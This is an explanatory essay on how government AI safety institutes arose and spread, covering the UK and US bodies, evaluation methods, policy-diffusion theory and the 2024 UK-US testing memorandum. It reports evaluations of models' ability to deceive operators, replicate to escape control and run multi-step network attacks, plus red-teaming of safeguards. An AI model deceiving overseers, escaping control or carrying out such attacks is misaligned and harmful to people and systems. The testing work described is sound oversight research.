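# The worldwide spread of government AI safety institutes

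## The first AI safety institute and what the model consists of

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that mainly tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. Within three years the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India, Australia, Germany and others had founded, designated or announced similar bodies, while China had built a looser association of existing organisations. These bodies differ widely in funding, staff and legal status, and the British and American ones have since dropped "safety" from their names. They share the idea that a government should employ people who can examine a new technology first-hand, whether or not the government goes on to regulate it.

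### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of a programme with a different purpose. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on very large quantities of text, images or sound that can then do many kinds of work. The models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot released in late 2022, are a familiar example. On 24 April ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. Judging by that day's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they mainly wanted to build "sovereign" British capacity in the technology, spread its use across the economy, and launch the first pilots in public services within six months. Safety mattered chiefly because businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust, though ministers also hoped to make the UK a standard bearer on safety. They modelled the taskforce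 on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

The taskforce's emphasis shifted toward safety over the summer. By June the government was planning a global summit on AI safety, and on the 18th it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as the taskforce's chair. Safety research in the run-up to the summit was to be a key focus. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. All the later testing would depend on this access.

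Hogarth then had to find people who could use that access. When he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team had more than 50 years of such experience in total. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 by 30 October. These totals can make a team look stronger than it is, since they don't show how many people it has. Hogarth also set up an advisory board that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He called the taskforce a "start-up inside government", but it was still subject to the usual Treasury spending controls, and ministers answered for it to Parliament.

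The September report also announced that the Foundation Model Taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a change Hogarth explained by the risks that the most capable systems might bring. The government defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones (Government Office for Science, 2023). The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a model that met the definition in 2023 would not meet it now. The government conceded that the term was contested, and it later extended the institute's scope to some narrow systems, built for a single task, that had a high potential for harm.

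Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he argued that only the developers were testing their models, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest, so they should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Yet he would not rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. A public body that tests models without controlling them follows from these premises, but the speech leaves open whether such a body is a first step towards regulation or a substitute for it.

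On 2 November, as the summit closed at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and continued the taskforce's funding level for the rest of the decade, provided the need persisted. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the ministry kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in the public sector and on strengthening British capability, which had been central to the April plan. The institute's narrow focus on safety dates from this split.

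### What it means to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The UK government set out four areas for the institute's first evaluations: whether a model could help malicious people, for instance with cyber-attacks or weapons; whether it would worsen social harms such as discrimination and manipulation; whether its safeguards could resist a determined attacker; and whether it could do things, such as deceive its operators or replicate itself, that might let it escape human control.

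Testers use three main methods. The one that takes the fewest resources is to give the model large sets of questions or tasks automatically, which produces broad but shallow results. In red-teaming, experts try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the model's safeguards; the AI Safety Institute planned to use the automated results to decide where the experts should look. In human uplift studies, researchers have novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and compare the results with what people manage using existing tools such as internet search. The AI Safety Institute likened these studies to randomised controlled trials in medicine.

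In a capture-the-flag exercise, which is common in computer security training, the evaluators prepare a computer system with a weakness, hide a short piece of text (the flag) inside, and instruct the model to retrieve it. The model succeeds if it finds and exploits the weakness and returns the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. Because results vary between attempts, the evaluators run each model several times and report the average success rate at each level of difficulty.

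In April 2026 the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, gave such exercises to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each exercise tests one skill in isolation, the institute's staff had also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. They estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole sequence in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

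The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The staff therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. They also expected that a larger computing budget would have raised the scores. So the figures overstate the danger to a well-guarded company and understate what the model could do with more resources, and a single pass mark would have shown neither problem. In 2023 the UK government had already said that evaluations were not pass/fail tests and warned that they might never fully establish the limits of a model's abilities.

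Testing of this kind is most useful before the public has the model, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. Testing at that stage requires pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. At Bletchley, ten countries and the European Union discussed this access with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that developers and governments both had a role in testing models before and after deployment. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to working with the institute on pre-deployment testing. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that the agreement was not legally binding and that China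 did not sign it.

### The "first wave" as of October 2024

A year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) published the fullest early account of what these bodies had in common, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute and identified three, the UK, the US and Japan, as a "first wave" that closely resembled one another. They presented their description as a snapshot of October 2024.

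On this account, first-wave institutes are governmental, technical and focused on safety. The British institute sits directly in its ministry, the American one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Japanese one in an agency for information technology. Specialists form the core of first-wave institutes, and in the British and American cases these included well-known researchers from outside government. The institutes deal with the risks of advanced models, leave the rest of AI policy to other departments, and have no regulatory powers.

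Araujo and colleagues also identified three functions, all of which draw on evaluations. Research develops the tests and the science behind them. Work on standards turns methods that prove reliable into common procedures for industry. Cooperation covers exchange with companies, academics and other governments, and a shared test gives them a common vocabulary.

Araujo and colleagues documented a design common to the three first-wave institutes, but only the British one had put it into practice to any great extent. By their own account, only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans, while Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development and would draw on evaluations from partners abroad. If research is a core function, the Japanese institute barely performed it. Araujo and colleagues also credit the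 design with benefits such as speed and freedom from political quarrels, but they say this is their opinion, and they did not compare the institutes with bodies built differently.

### How it differs from a regulator, a standards body and a university laboratory

The UK government wrote that its institute was not a regulator and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A regulator can demand information, forbid a product or fine its maker, whereas the institute's staff can report alarming findings to the developer and ministers. The AI Safety Institute also insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates", so a good result does not amount to approval. The European Union's AI Office differed from comparable bodies in 2024 because it also enforced legislation.

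The main dispute about the model is whether its lack of powers is a strength. Araujo and colleagues argue that having no powers keeps an institute small and expert, and that companies cooperate anyway because they expect tougher measures if they refuse. But this works only if companies believe the government would act, and Sunak had just told them he was in no hurry to do so. Araujo and colleagues also mention press reports, which the UK institute denied, that some developers had not given it the access it sought. They note the concern that an institute so dependent on companies' goodwill may struggle to stay impartial.

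Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write common rules and specifications, and they work slowly because they have to get many parties to agree. An AI safety institute can move faster and works at an earlier stage, developing methods of measurement and evidence about which ones work. The two roles can overlap. The US institute is part of a standards agency, while in the UK a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, kept the job of setting AI standards. Critics had already asked whether the new bodies duplicated existing ones.

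An institute's staff work to a government mandate, may see models that nobody outside the developer has seen, and hold back some results because they are sensitive, whereas university researchers mostly choose their own questions and publish their answers. The British government maintained that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the Technology Secretary to a House of Lords committee, added that such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors. The claim is too strong if it means that outsiders cannot test for dangerous abilities at all. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the taskforce's first partners, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release for the ability to replicate and adapt without human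 help. The better case for a public body is that few organisations did such work, nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' own tests, and some questions, such as those about weapons, need secret knowledge to ask properly.

### The puzzle of its spread

Much of this design came from British circumstances that year. The government was reluctant to legislate, already had a taskforce with money and promises of access, and wanted something to announce at the summit it was hosting. The institute had no results when it launched, and its first milestone was to build an evaluation process in time for the next year's models. Other governments were still interested. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists partnerships with Singapore and with a US institute that was only just being announced, a welcome from Japan and Canada, and a cooler response from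 Germany, which was "interestedly taking notice". The UK government's summary of the summit already referred to "AI Safety Institutes" in the plural.

Eleven months later, there were seven such bodies by Araujo and colleagues' count. They described the similarity between the bodies as perhaps the first case of different governments adopting much the same kind of AI institution. Their work did not cover why so many governments chose this form, or why they did so quickly.

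## Why governments copy each other, and what each explanation predicts

For several decades, social scientists have studied how policies spread between governments, in fields as different as mass schooling, privatisation and smoking bans. Most now define policy diffusion as a process in which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, contrasted this with the null hypothesis that each government decides independently. To show diffusion, a researcher has to show that conditions inside each country cannot account for which governments adopted a policy and when. Many governments adopting the same policy is not enough, because diffusion refers to the influence between them, as Gilardi (2016) stressed in *Four Ways We Can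 Improve Policy Diffusion Research*.

### Separate reactions to the same event

In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies and took the recurring patterns as evidence of general laws. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some societies might have borrowed their customs from others, so Tylor could be counting one invention several times. Researchers call this Galton's problem. People who study governments can also mistake borrowing for independent invention, or make the opposite error and mistake independent decisions for borrowing. The sociologist Max Weber illustrated the second error with people in a street who put up their umbrellas at the same moment because of the rain, not because of each other.

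A common shock is an event that moves many governments at once without any of them influencing another. For AI safety institutes, the obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the public alarm that followed. Simmons and colleagues accept that such events matter but doubt that an event alone can explain a pattern of adoption. They point out that falling transport and communication costs made it more expensive for every country to keep its economy closed, yet countries opened up at very different speeds. Similarly, ChatGPT became known almost everywhere within months, but most governments have founded no institute. The common shock explanation therefore needs an added claim about national differences, for instance that countries with a large AI industry felt the event more strongly.

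The shape of the spread does little to show whether governments are copying each other. Simmons and colleagues plotted privatisation, financial openness and democracy over two decades and found the same S-shaped curve each time, with a few early movers, a rush, and then a levelling off. Many researchers associate this curve with diffusion, but governments reacting separately to one event would also produce it if a few reacted quickly, most at a middling speed and a few slowly.

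### Copying a respected form

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike, even as their managers try to improve them. Organisations conform to the wishes of those they depend on, such as the state. They copy others that seem successful, especially when their own goals are ambiguous and nobody understands the technology well. And professionals who trained together and move between employers bring the same idea of the proper way to do things. The paper proposes hypotheses based on these processes but does not test them.

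Governments in 2023 closely fitted the second description. Officials had no settled way to measure the dangers of an advanced model, as the British government's caveats about its own tests showed. The third process is also plausible, because few researchers had relevant experience and many of them knew one another.

In diffusion research, emulation means adopting a policy because respected peers have it, without evidence that it works. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish it from learning by whether the copier pays attention to the other actor or to the action and its consequences. A child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while a child who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did is emulating him. Gilardi adds that emulation shifts the burden of proof over time. At first, advocates of a new policy have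 to justify it, but once it is widely accepted, opponents have to explain why their country should go without it.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why such copying need not produce the same work everywhere. Organisations adopt the formal structures (the offices, job titles, programmes and stated goals that appear on paper) that society considers proper. Doing so brings them legitimacy and money whether or not the work improves. These structures often get in the way of practical needs, so managers usually keep them for outsiders and let the actual work proceed separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid measuring results. In the paper's examples, hospitals pay little attention to cure rates, and firms employ economists because they reassure investors, though perhaps nobody reads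 their analyses.

Organisations of the same type may look alike on paper but differ greatly in practice, so the shared name of AI safety institutes is weak evidence of what their staff do. Decoupling is also more likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan gave research units and government bureaucracies as examples, and an AI safety institute is both. In their account, the staff of a decoupled organisation often believe in its stated purpose and work to make it real, so symbolic adoption (the name and the announcement) can turn into substantive adoption (staff, money, access to models and published work) some years later.

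In poor countries, a thin institution may also reflect a lack of resources rather than bad faith. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by David Strang and Patricia Chang of international labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many developing countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The developing countries had accepted the norm but lacked the means to carry it out.

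### Learning from results

Learning means adopting or changing a policy because of evidence about its results elsewhere. In the version that economists favour, a government starts with beliefs about which policies work, then revises those beliefs and its confidence in them as new evidence comes in. Consistent evidence makes the government more confident, but it can still draw the wrong lesson from others' experience.

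Governments also cannot study everything, so they tend to look at famous successes and at countries they already talk to. Some treat the number of earlier adopters as evidence. But if the third government adopts a policy because two others did, and the fourth because three did, the growing number adds no new information about whether the policy works, and each newcomer has set aside its own doubts. Economists call this herding, and although it begins as a rational inference, it becomes hard to distinguish from emulation.

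Gilardi distinguishes three things a government might learn about a policy: whether it achieves its goals, how difficult it is to implement, and whether it is politically popular. Evidence on these arrives at different times. Shipan and Volden observe that the steps needed to pass a policy are visible the day it passes, whereas its effects may take months or years to assess.

Their own study shows how researchers can pull the mechanisms apart in favourable conditions. They took the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and recorded when each adopted restrictions on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to tobacco. For every year in which a city had not yet adopted a given restriction, they estimated the probability that it would do so, and they gave each mechanism a measure of its own:

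- The measure for learning was the share of the state's population that already lived under a local restriction of the same kind.
- For economic competition they used the population of nearby cities without the restriction, relative to the city's own. Restaurant owners fear that smokers will drive to the next town.
- Imitation depended on whether the nearest larger city had adopted.
- Coercion depended on whether the state had passed its own law, and whether that law barred cities from acting.

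Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four explanations. Imitation was shorter-lived than the others, as they had expected, since a city that wants to resemble a leader either does so quickly or moves on to copying something else. Larger cities learned more from others and imitated less.

Shipan and Volden had no data on how well the restrictions worked in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn instead. They justified this by noting that public-health research had shown that such laws work and that cities hardly ever repealed them. Neither reason applies to AI safety institutes, because no comparable research exists on whether an institute makes AI safer, and the British and American governments, which founded the first two, have both altered theirs. Counting how many institutes already existed when a government founded its own would therefore be almost useless as a measure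 of learning.

### Agreement, competition and pressure

Simmons and colleagues describe diffusion as characteristically uncoordinated, meaning that governments watch one another and then act on their own. The spread of AI safety institutes does not quite fit, because ministers and officials from the countries concerned met repeatedly at international summits, beginning at Bletchley Park. Summit coordination means that governments adopt an institute because they agreed to do so together, or because a summit gave them a deadline, an audience or a place in a group. The first is a much stronger claim, because a government that founds an institute to keep a promise might otherwise have none, while one that brings forward an announcement for a summit would have founded its institute anyway, a few months later.

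Competition means adopting a policy to attract or keep resources that would otherwise go to a rival. It has strong support in economic policy. In Simmons and colleagues' collection, a study of bilateral investment treaties found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. It found no emulation between countries that shared a region, a language or a colonial past. An institute without regulatory powers changes little for an investor, so this motive is weaker for institutes, but governments might still compete for AI companies' offices or for scarce researchers. If they do, institutes should spread between economic rivals, and founding documents should emphasize investment.

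Coercion means that a powerful government, or an organisation acting for it, changes a weaker government's incentives until it adopts a policy. Simmons and colleagues say that to demonstrate coercion, a researcher must name the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure, for example through loan conditions. The British government offered partnerships in 2023 and had no evident means of punishing a refusal. A softer version is conceivable, in which large countries require an institute for entry to an international group and small countries lose by staying out. In practice, that would be hard to distinguish from summit coordination, since joining the group is the incentive in both.

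### Six things to observe

The remaining serious explanations are emulation, learning, summit coordination and common shock. The table lists what each would predict if it were the main cause of the spread.

| What to observe | Emulation | Learning | Summit coordination | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a respected government adopts, often before it has results; the effect fades | After the pioneer has published results, and for years afterwards | Bunched just before or during summits | Soon after the event, in an order that follows national circumstances; some plans predate the British institute |
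| Reasons in founding documents | National standing, the example of peers | Particular findings, methods or mistakes abroad | Summit declarations, promises to partners, membership of a group | The technology and its risks at home; foreign institutes absent or marginal |
| Organisational form | A close copy of the name and stated functions, even where it suits local administration badly | A selective copy that leaves out what failed | A shared minimum, such as a name and a contact point, with large differences behind it | Varied forms that follow each country's administrative habits |
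| Resources | Small beside the stated mission | In proportion to the functions for which there is evidence | Enough to take part in the group's meetings and projects | In proportion to the country's AI industry and sense of danger |
| Joint work | Agreements and memberships, few shared results | Exchange of methods, after which institutes change their own tests | Projects timed for summits and dependent on the host's interest | Little beyond ordinary scientific contact |
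| Reaction when the pioneer changes course | Quick copying of the change, whatever the reason for it | Change only where the pioneer's reasons or results convince | The group changes together, or argues about it | No pattern; each government follows its own politics |

Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that a government that mainly wants the legitimacy an institute brings has little reason to keep spending after the announcement, because it already has most of what it wanted. A government that wants useful test results gets none until it has hired people who can produce them.

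The last row is less certain than it looks. Shipan and Volden describe imitators that copy a particular leader, and these should follow when the leader changes its mind. Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that adopt a form everyone has come to regard as proper, which can outlast its inventor's enthusiasm. So if the UK drops the word "safety" and another government keeps it, that government may have learned something, be honouring an agreement, or be emulating an idea of good practice that no longer depends on the UK. Quick copying is good evidence that a government is emulating the pioneer, but a lack of copying is poor evidence against emulation in general.

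### When one observation fits two explanations

Researchers have often used the same indicator to measure different mechanisms. Gilardi reports that he and Martino Maggetti reviewed the indicators used in more than 100 diffusion studies. The studies used geographic closeness to measure learning in ten cases and emulation in eleven. They used joint membership of an organisation to measure emulation fourteen times, learning seven times and competition once. Only a policy's success came close to being used for a single mechanism, with eighteen uses for learning, three for emulation and none for competition.

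For AI safety institutes, the equivalent of joint membership is belonging to the international network that several of them formed. Membership fits summit coordination by definition, but it also fits learning, because members can exchange methods, and emulation, because membership confers standing. Members' later behavior is better evidence of which explanation applies. If an institute changes its own tests after a joint exercise, it has probably learned something. If joint exercises stop when no summit is approaching, the summits were probably the reason for them.

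Timing separates learning from the other explanations more clearly, because a government cannot learn from a policy's results before there are any. The British institute had no results when it opened in November 2023, and the American government announced its own in the same few days, so the Americans were not responding to evidence of what the British institute had achieved. This inference is limited because Gilardi distinguishes three kinds of learning. By that date the British taskforce had shown that a ministry could recruit AI researchers and obtain promises of access from companies. Another government might reasonably have been encouraged by this, but it would have learned only that such a body was feasible, not whether it was useful. A government that adopted early may also have copied first and learned later, which would show in how it revised its institute.

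A founding date close to a summit is ambiguous in a different way, because host governments can time a summit to follow a shock, and ministers like to save announcements for an audience. Budget decisions, job advertisements and internal plans from before the summit would suggest that it affected only the date. If the commitment first appeared in a summit text and the government then hurried to find a ministry to house the new body, that would suggest the summit also influenced the decision to create it.

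Founding documents are the easiest source to consult and perhaps the least reliable. A government that has borrowed an idea may prefer to present it as its own, and one that has barely looked abroad may cite foreign examples to seem well informed. Even sincere reasons can come from elsewhere. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how American states discussed smoking restrictions, found that some of the ways people in a state described the issue could be predicted from how common the restrictions already were in the states it tended to follow. A founding document that mentions only risks at home may therefore describe them in terms taken from another country. Borrowed details are easier to recognize. If a document adopts a particular test, or explains why it departs from the British design, that is much better evidence that the government looked at what others did than a sentence about international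 leadership.

Gilardi recommends placebo tests, which look for diffusion where there should be none. One study found that laws against human trafficking spread between countries with many road connections, as one would expect if traffickers change routes when one country cracks down. Road connections made no difference to the spread of victim protection laws, which give traffickers no reason to change routes. A similar test could be applied to AI safety institutes. If the summits caused governments to found institutes, those governments should not have sped up in the same weeks on AI measures that the summits did not concern, such as subsidies for computing or training for civil servants. If they did, a general surge of interest in AI is the simpler explanation.

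The mechanisms can also work together. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of cuts in public employment by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, who found that governments responded to evidence that such cuts helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors did. Governments learned mainly from evidence that fit prevailing economic opinion, so both learning and emulation shaped the same decision. With AI safety institutes, a shock might explain why governments wanted to act, a summit why they announced an institute in a certain month, and emulation why they chose an institute over a regulator or a research grant. Asking which mechanism explains each of these choices is more useful than looking for a single cause.

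### What a dozen cases can support

Shipan and Volden's method needs a lot of data. They studied three policies in 675 cities over 25 years, which gave them about 50,000 combinations of city, year and policy before they dropped each city from the data on a policy it had already adopted. This let them compare four mechanisms while controlling for seven characteristics of each city. There are perhaps a dozen AI safety institutes, depending on who counts as an adopter, and they were founded within three years. A statistical model with four mechanisms and even a few national characteristics would have nearly as many quantities to estimate as cases, so many different answers would fit equally well.

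Simpler tests are possible but fragile. Suppose twelve governments had announced institutes and the weeks around summits made up a quarter of the period. If each government had picked its date at random, about three announcements would fall in those weeks. Six or more would fall there roughly 5 per cent of the time, which is around the conventional limit for statistical significance. Now suppose six did, but a researcher dates one of them from the budget instead of the minister's speech, which moves it away from the summit. Five or more would fall near a summit by chance about 16 per cent of the time, so the result would no longer be significant. These figures are invented, but a single disputed date could change a real result in the same way.

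Another difficulty is deciding which governments without an AI safety institute count as potential adopters. Shipan and Volden could compare cities that had adopted a policy with cities that could have but had not yet done so. If the comparison for institutes includes every country in the world, wealth and technical capacity will seem to explain nearly all the differences in adoption. If it includes only the countries that attended the summits, it cannot show whether attending made adoption more likely.

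The remaining approach is to follow each government closely and look for observations that one explanation allows and another rules out. A single well-dated plan that predates the British announcement is stronger evidence against emulation in that country than a correlation across the whole dozen could be. Deviant cases are especially useful. If a government experienced the same shock, had ample technical capacity and was invited to the same summits, but still chose a different kind of body, then those three conditions together were not sufficient to produce an institute.

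## The founding of the US institute and its 2024 agreement with the UK

The US government announced an AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak announced the British one. If the idea spread from one government to another, this is the earliest case. Most of the evidence is what the two governments published at the time.

### Six days in autumn 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that, among other things, directed the Department of Commerce to ask developers of the most advanced models to disclose their red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures. The summit at Bletchley Park opened on 1 November, with Vice President Kamala Harris in Britain to attend. The same day, the US government announced that the department would create an institute inside NIST, its standards agency. The British institute formally opened on 2 November.

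Which government came first depends on the date chosen. Insurance Journal (2024) placed the British announcement in October and the American one in November. TIME, apparently counting from the British opening, described the institutes as founded one day apart, with the American one first. The comparison is also uneven because the British institute took over a working taskforce, while the American one began as a plan. In April 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the American institute had still not been formed.

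American officials explained the institute in three texts. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would put into practice NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said it would support the duties Biden had just given the department. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the British launch and then announced an American institute "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". All three texts present the British institute as a future partner rather than as a model for the American one.

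### Copy, joint plan or common cause

The American government had been working on the risks of advanced AI for months. In May 2023 Harris met the heads of leading AI companies, and fifteen companies later made voluntary commitments, including red-teaming their models. Anthropic publicly asked that year for another $15 million for NIST's AI safety research, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The administration's alarm about advanced AI could have led it to give NIST much the same work even if it had known nothing of the British taskforce.

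That alarm does not explain why both governments used the same name within a week. The Americans could have borrowed the name in the six days after Sunak made the British plan public, but by 1 November they had also chosen a host agency, planned a consortium of outside organisations and promised a formal partnership with the British. They had probably settled these matters earlier, and if so they probably knew of the British plan before Sunak's announcement. Araujo and colleagues judged that the British process leading to the summit "heavily influenced" all the first-wave institutes, and noted that observers usually credit the UK with the model. The UK's taskforce dates from April 2023, so the British had a government team for advanced models first, but the date does not show what the two governments had discussed.

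Gilardi's idea of a placebo test can be applied to the other AI measures the White House announced on the same day. These included draft rules for the government's own use of AI, a hackathon against fraudulent calls that use AI-generated voices, and more than $200 million from philanthropic foundations. Most of them had little to do with the summit's subject, the dangers of advanced models. The administration was releasing many AI measures that week, so it might have created the institute without a summit. But the White House tied the whole package to Harris's trip, and the summit was one of the two reasons for the trip. The summit very likely determined the date of the announcement, though its effect on the decision to create the institute is much harder to establish.

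The work planned for the American institute also differed from the British design. Besides evaluating dangerous capabilities, its staff were to write technical guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy for regulators considering new rules. Sunak had announced the British institute while arguing against a rush to regulate. If the two governments had designed their institutes together, they would probably have described them more similarly. In April 2024, when they were certainly coordinating, they issued almost identical press releases, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* and the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

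Both governments had an interest in how the story was told. The White House described its announcements as a demonstration of American leadership. Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, called the UK institute the first state-backed organisation "focused on advanced AI for the public interest" in a written statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). An American official had nothing to gain from crediting the British with the idea, and a British minister had much to gain from claiming it, so neither the American silence nor the British claim is strong evidence of where the idea came from. The public record of private talks is weaker evidence still. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting*, on a conversation with Donelan after the summit, records that Raimondo looked forward to working with the British institute, which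 is what her department wanted the public to know.

This evidence suggests that the institute's tasks came mostly from American domestic policy, and NIST would probably have received them anyway. The name, and perhaps the decision to present the work as a separate institute, probably came from Britain through talks before the summit. A single American memo from the summer of 2023 proposing an "AI safety institute" would overturn the conclusion about British influence.

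### An institute inside a standards agency

Raimondo justified choosing NIST by citing its long history of producing "scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks". The standards NIST helps develop are largely voluntary. A company adopts one because customers, insurers or regulators recognise it, and NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it. Companies are more likely to use a method they helped write, so work on a standard usually begins with gathering the people who will apply it.

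Raimondo therefore announced a consortium along with the institute, and NIST set it up in early 2024 with about 200 members from industry, universities, civil society and government. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI joined. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, lists nine areas in which members were to contribute, including red-teaming methods, testing environments, the authentication of digital content and the skills that workers need. Membership later grew to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST did not publicly share records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

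The British taskforce began by seeking researchers and access to models, and left standards to another body. The Americans began with a large consortium, which was in place by February 2024. They had no agreements on access to models until August, and published their first test of a new model in November. TIME reported initial funding of $10 million for the American institute and £100 million for the British one.

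Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, defended its work on commercial grounds. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she told CSIS. CSIS compared the institutes with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and rates them with up to five stars, and suggested that AI companies might one day tell customers that their models had passed an institute's tests. Unlike the institutes, however, the traffic agency also sets binding standards and can order recalls. The comparison also conflicts with both institutes' refusal to let anyone treat their results as approval.

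The American institute was created by executive action, and companies soon asked Congress to establish it in law. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter requesting this in October 2024, after a similar letter in July. They argued that the institute mattered for innovation and national security "as other nations around the world are establishing their own AI Safety Institutes". A year earlier, Raimondo had needed to explain why the US should have an institute. The companies could now cite foreign institutes, some of which had followed the American example, as a reason to keep it. Gilardi describes this shift in the burden of proof as a mark of emulation, though the companies were also defending a body that suited them. Because the institute still depended on executive action, a new administration could easily change it, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

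### The memorandum of April 2024

At Bletchley, Raimondo had promised a formal partnership, and on 1 April 2024, five months after the summit, she and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it the culmination of that commitment. The memorandum is the summit's clearest effect on the American institute.

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, the institutes intended to:

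- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a model already open to the public;
- work together on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

They also intended to work with other governments on standards for safety testing.

Almost every item in the summary is something the two sides "intend" to do, and they would only "explore" exchanging staff. The summary gives no deadlines, budgets or penalties. Its reference to contracts matters because an agreement between a company and one institute could prevent that institute from sharing what it had learned with the other. The UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* (both institutes used the abbreviation AISI) went further than the summary and said the two would "share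 model access". A later technology agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, again listed the exchange of talent between the institutes as an aim.

Donelan told the Financial Times, as SiliconANGLE reported, that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the US National Security Agency. The comparison suggests that the two sides would trust each other with material they would not show others. She told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, since the British one was already running. As a British minister she had reason to stress Britain's importance, but the state of the two institutes in April 2024 supports her account. Donelan and Raimondo both spoke of a wider network to come. Raimondo expected it to include other kinds of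 scientific organisation as well as safety institutes, and in May she launched the Network at the summit in Seoul.

### Access to models before release

The memorandum between the two governments did not give either institute a model to test, so they needed the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that in June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and that the results also went to the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the suspicion that the British testers may have received only shallow access, meaning that they could not use Anthropic's techniques for getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The suspicion rested on what Anthropic had left out of its own description, which is thin evidence, but shallow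 access is a real problem because testers may miss dangerous abilities that users find later.

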